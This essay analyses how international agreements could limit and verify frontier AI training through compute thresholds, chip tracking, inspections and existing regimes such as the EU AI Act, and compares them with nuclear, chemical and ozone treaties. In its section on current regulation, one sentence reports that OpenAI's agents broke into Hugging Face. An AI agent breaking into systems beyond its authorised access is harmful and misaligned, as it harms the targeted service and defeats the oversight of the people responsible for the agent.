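Most proposals to limit dangerous AI focus on compute, because monitoring requires something that outsiders can count. Chips are physical objects, and the advanced ones depend on a handful of suppliers. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Algorithms and data are harder to track because they take up almost no space and anyone can copy them in minutes, while electricity has too many other uses. One proposal based on compute is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

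A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic sums that a chip does. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 of these per second in practice, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so this run would draw about 29 megawatts, as much as roughly 24,000 American homes. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A run of this size would therefore be hard to hide in a purpose-built data centre.

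A run at the threshold would still use only a tiny part of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, enough for about 700 such runs at once if all the chips were as fast as those in the example. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Smaller companies are probably using most of these for ordinary work, and an intelligence agency could find many that a research group using public sources can't. But 300,000 missing chips would be enough for ten runs at the threshold.

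### Why compute is becoming a weaker handle

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If training efficiency went on doubling every 4.5 months, the estimate Chan and colleagues use, and chips got no faster, the example would shrink like this:

| Years later | Computing for the same ability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
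| 1 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,600 | 4.6 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 720 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 110 | 0.1 megawatts |

Within a year, the training run's power use falls below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect, and it would do so even if efficiency improved only threefold a year. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in more companies and universities doing harmless work.

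*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a critic who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the link between computing and risk keeps changing. That is a good argument against thresholds that nobody updates, but a weaker one against thresholds in general, because the newest abilities still tend to appear first in the largest models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that no agreement could keep an ability rare for ever. They would use oversight of the largest projects to understand new abilities and build defences before those abilities spread. Based on the figures in the table, that might give defenders a year or two.

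Developers also increasingly get better results by using more computing to run a finished model, such as by letting it work longer on a problem. Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it. At the time, many of the techniques stopped helping beyond a certain amount of computing. Ord also thought that counting this computing towards the threshold would cause serious problems. One difficulty is that nobody knows, when training ends, how much computing others will later use to run the model.

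*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that every one applies to training and none creates a duty based on running a model. Under those thresholds, a company that uses 100 chips to answer customers' questions therefore has the same duties as one that uses 100,000 to run the same model as a huge research team, although the research team could be far more dangerous.

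### How inspectors could check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was the first detailed proposal for checking AI training through the chips it runs on. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data and settings, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training from that record to see whether they got the same snapshots. Governments would track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could build up an uncounted supply.

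Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of the chips and inspectors checked n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one that took part would be

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a training run uses 1% of the world's chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example are only 0.14% of the world's total, so inspectors would need to check about 2,100 for about the same chance. This assumes that every chip keeps honest records and that inspectors have a complete list of chips. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all.

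Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions: whether the developer did what it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known data centres also did anything undeclared, and whether there are any hidden data centres. They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions, with inspections and satellite images as supplements.

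| Method | What it can show | Cost to secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and reports made by the chips | Which code, data and model a chip ran | Low, if chips release only a pass or fail | Low, because current security features are not reliable enough |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | High unless both sides examine and trust the devices | Low for the strongest versions, which need new hardware |
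| Power meters and similar sensors, plus repeats of sample work | Whether declared work accounts for the computing done | Moderate, because repeating work needs the developer's code and data | Partial, with wide margins of error |
| Data-centre inspections | How many chips are there and whether anyone has tampered with them | Moderate, because inspectors enter private sites | Fairly high, with nuclear inspections as a model |
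| Satellite and energy data | That a large site exists | Low | High, but they can't show what the chips are doing |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a company's account | Moderate, limited by agreeing on the questions | High, with uncertain results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Moderate, limited by narrow rules on disclosure | High, with uncertain results |
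| National intelligence | Possible evidence on all four questions | High, because states spy without permission | Already in use |

Records kept by the chips themselves could provide the most information, but they would take the most work. Baker and colleagues describe the track record of chip security as mixed at best, and estimate that replacing 4 million flawed chips would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in the newer count would cost about $600 billion. Separate devices would be easier to secure and could often be installed in existing data centres, but they would monitor the chips from outside and so provide only indirect evidence of what the chips were doing.

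Protecting secrets is harder when inspecting AI projects than when inspecting most weapons, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. One solution is a small, secure computer centre where the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines and the developer controls what information leaves, which might be only the word "pass". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features that some chips already have. This is encouraging, but a British institute and an American company trust each other far more than the US and Chinese governments do.

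Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, because companies need many employees to build a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government would struggle to keep that many people quiet. Baker and colleagues also warned that automation could reduce the number of people who know what a project is doing. That warning looks more serious now that AI writes most of the code at some companies, although people still build and maintain the data centres.

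A cheat needs only one gap, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres will be the weakest part. Tracking new chips and watching known sites can still work when the amount of computing that matters is small, but a small hidden site looks much like any other building. They also found that existing proposals pay more attention to monitoring known sites. Recent technical work shows the same imbalance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record what enters and leaves a data centre, but does not cover undeclared computers.

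Export controls may offer a way to practise monitoring AI across borders. The United States already wants to know where its chips end up, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks for this purpose could later support an international agreement. It rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established and invasive only during setup. Audits of how much computing cloud companies sell to each customer would be new and relatively invasive. China might reasonably distrust tools that its rival first developed to restrict its access to chips, and would be more likely to accept jointly developed ones. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, recommend mutually trusted research on verification. They consider technical proofs, infrastructure checks and oversight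 by people to be complementary, and say that the methods vary in maturity.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI. They are probably right about a company whose own government can send in auditors. Checking a state determined to hide a project is much harder, and Baker and colleagues think it will remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

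Even perfect verification would only show that a developer had followed the rule. If the rule were a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a smaller model proved dangerous, inspectors would still report full compliance. Verification can also do harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power in whoever runs it. Partly for this reason, the schemes proposed by Shavit and by Baker and colleagues cover only large collections of specialised chips. Shavit considered policing people's personal computers unacceptable.

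### Nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties

In early 1963, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and both went on testing underground. An early AI agreement might similarly cover large, visible data centres and leave out whatever is harder to check.

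Three later systems are the usual models for AI.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials counted | Uranium and plutonium | Declared weapons, and industrial chemicals that could make them | Production, imports and exports of gases that damage ozone |
| Inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None; governments report and independent scientists measure the air |
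| Response to a breach | The IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend a country's rights or refer the case to the UN | Help with compliance first, then possible trade limits |

Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it tries to detect the loss of that much. Its inspectors concentrated on declared sites until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how much they could miss. Many countries have since accepted broader inspections. The comparison with AI fails because a model, unlike plutonium, can be copied any number of times after a single undetected training run. Inspectors can also pick up traces of uranium with a cotton swab, but a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used for weather forecasting.

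AI negotiators might hope to match the record of the chemical weapons inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of another, although none ever has. Syria lost its voting rights in 2021 after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons, a mild penalty for such a serious offence. However, most armies no longer had much use for these weapons, while governments badly want advanced AI. Inspectors can also identify a nerve agent in a laboratory, but there is no equally reliable test for whether an AI model is dangerous.

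The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a treaty can succeed without international inspectors. Every country has joined, and poorer ones receive money to replace the gases it bans. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. AI has no equivalent of this check, because training a model releases no gas that other countries can measure. Industry also found good substitutes for the banned gases, but nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that gives the same advantages without the risk.

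### What regulators can demand now

Of the cross-border schemes, the European Union's AI Act has the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the amount in the worked example. The company must notify the Commission, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk that humans lose control of them.

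Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

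A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that regulators hear about an incident first. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the next incident will be a better test. Staffing may be a bigger limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, compared with about 500 at the OPCW.

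The other international schemes depend on cooperation:

| Scheme | What it collects | Can it compel disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, test results, incident reports and access to models | Yes, from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies' answers about how they manage risks | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Results of joint tests and shared methods | No |
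| White House accord with six companies | Promises of internal controls and outside audits | No |

The Hiroshima framework grew out of a G7 agreement in 2023, and the OECD hosts it. Companies that develop advanced AI can fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers so that readers can compare them. *Inside AI risk management* begins the OECD's analysis of reports under version 2.0, and *Bridging frameworks* argues that the framework and the EU's rules complement each other. Voluntary answers are useful for learning what careful companies do, but they are a poor way to find careless ones, which can decline to answer.

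The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. Its members have tested models together and compared methods, which could help countries with little expertise of their own. The network has no power to enter a company or demand access to a model. Britain's institute tests unreleased models because developers let it. The EU's AI Office, also a member, has legal powers, but they come from the AI Act.

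At the end of September 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page agreement at the White House, promising to maintain strong internal controls and work with outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the agreement sets out no consequences for companies that ignore it. Some domestic laws are stricter. California requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and China requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities.

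None of these laws lets one government check what another is secretly building. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses and largely leaves out models that a company uses only for its own internal work. A laboratory in California or Beijing that offers nothing in Europe does not have to give the AI Office any documents.
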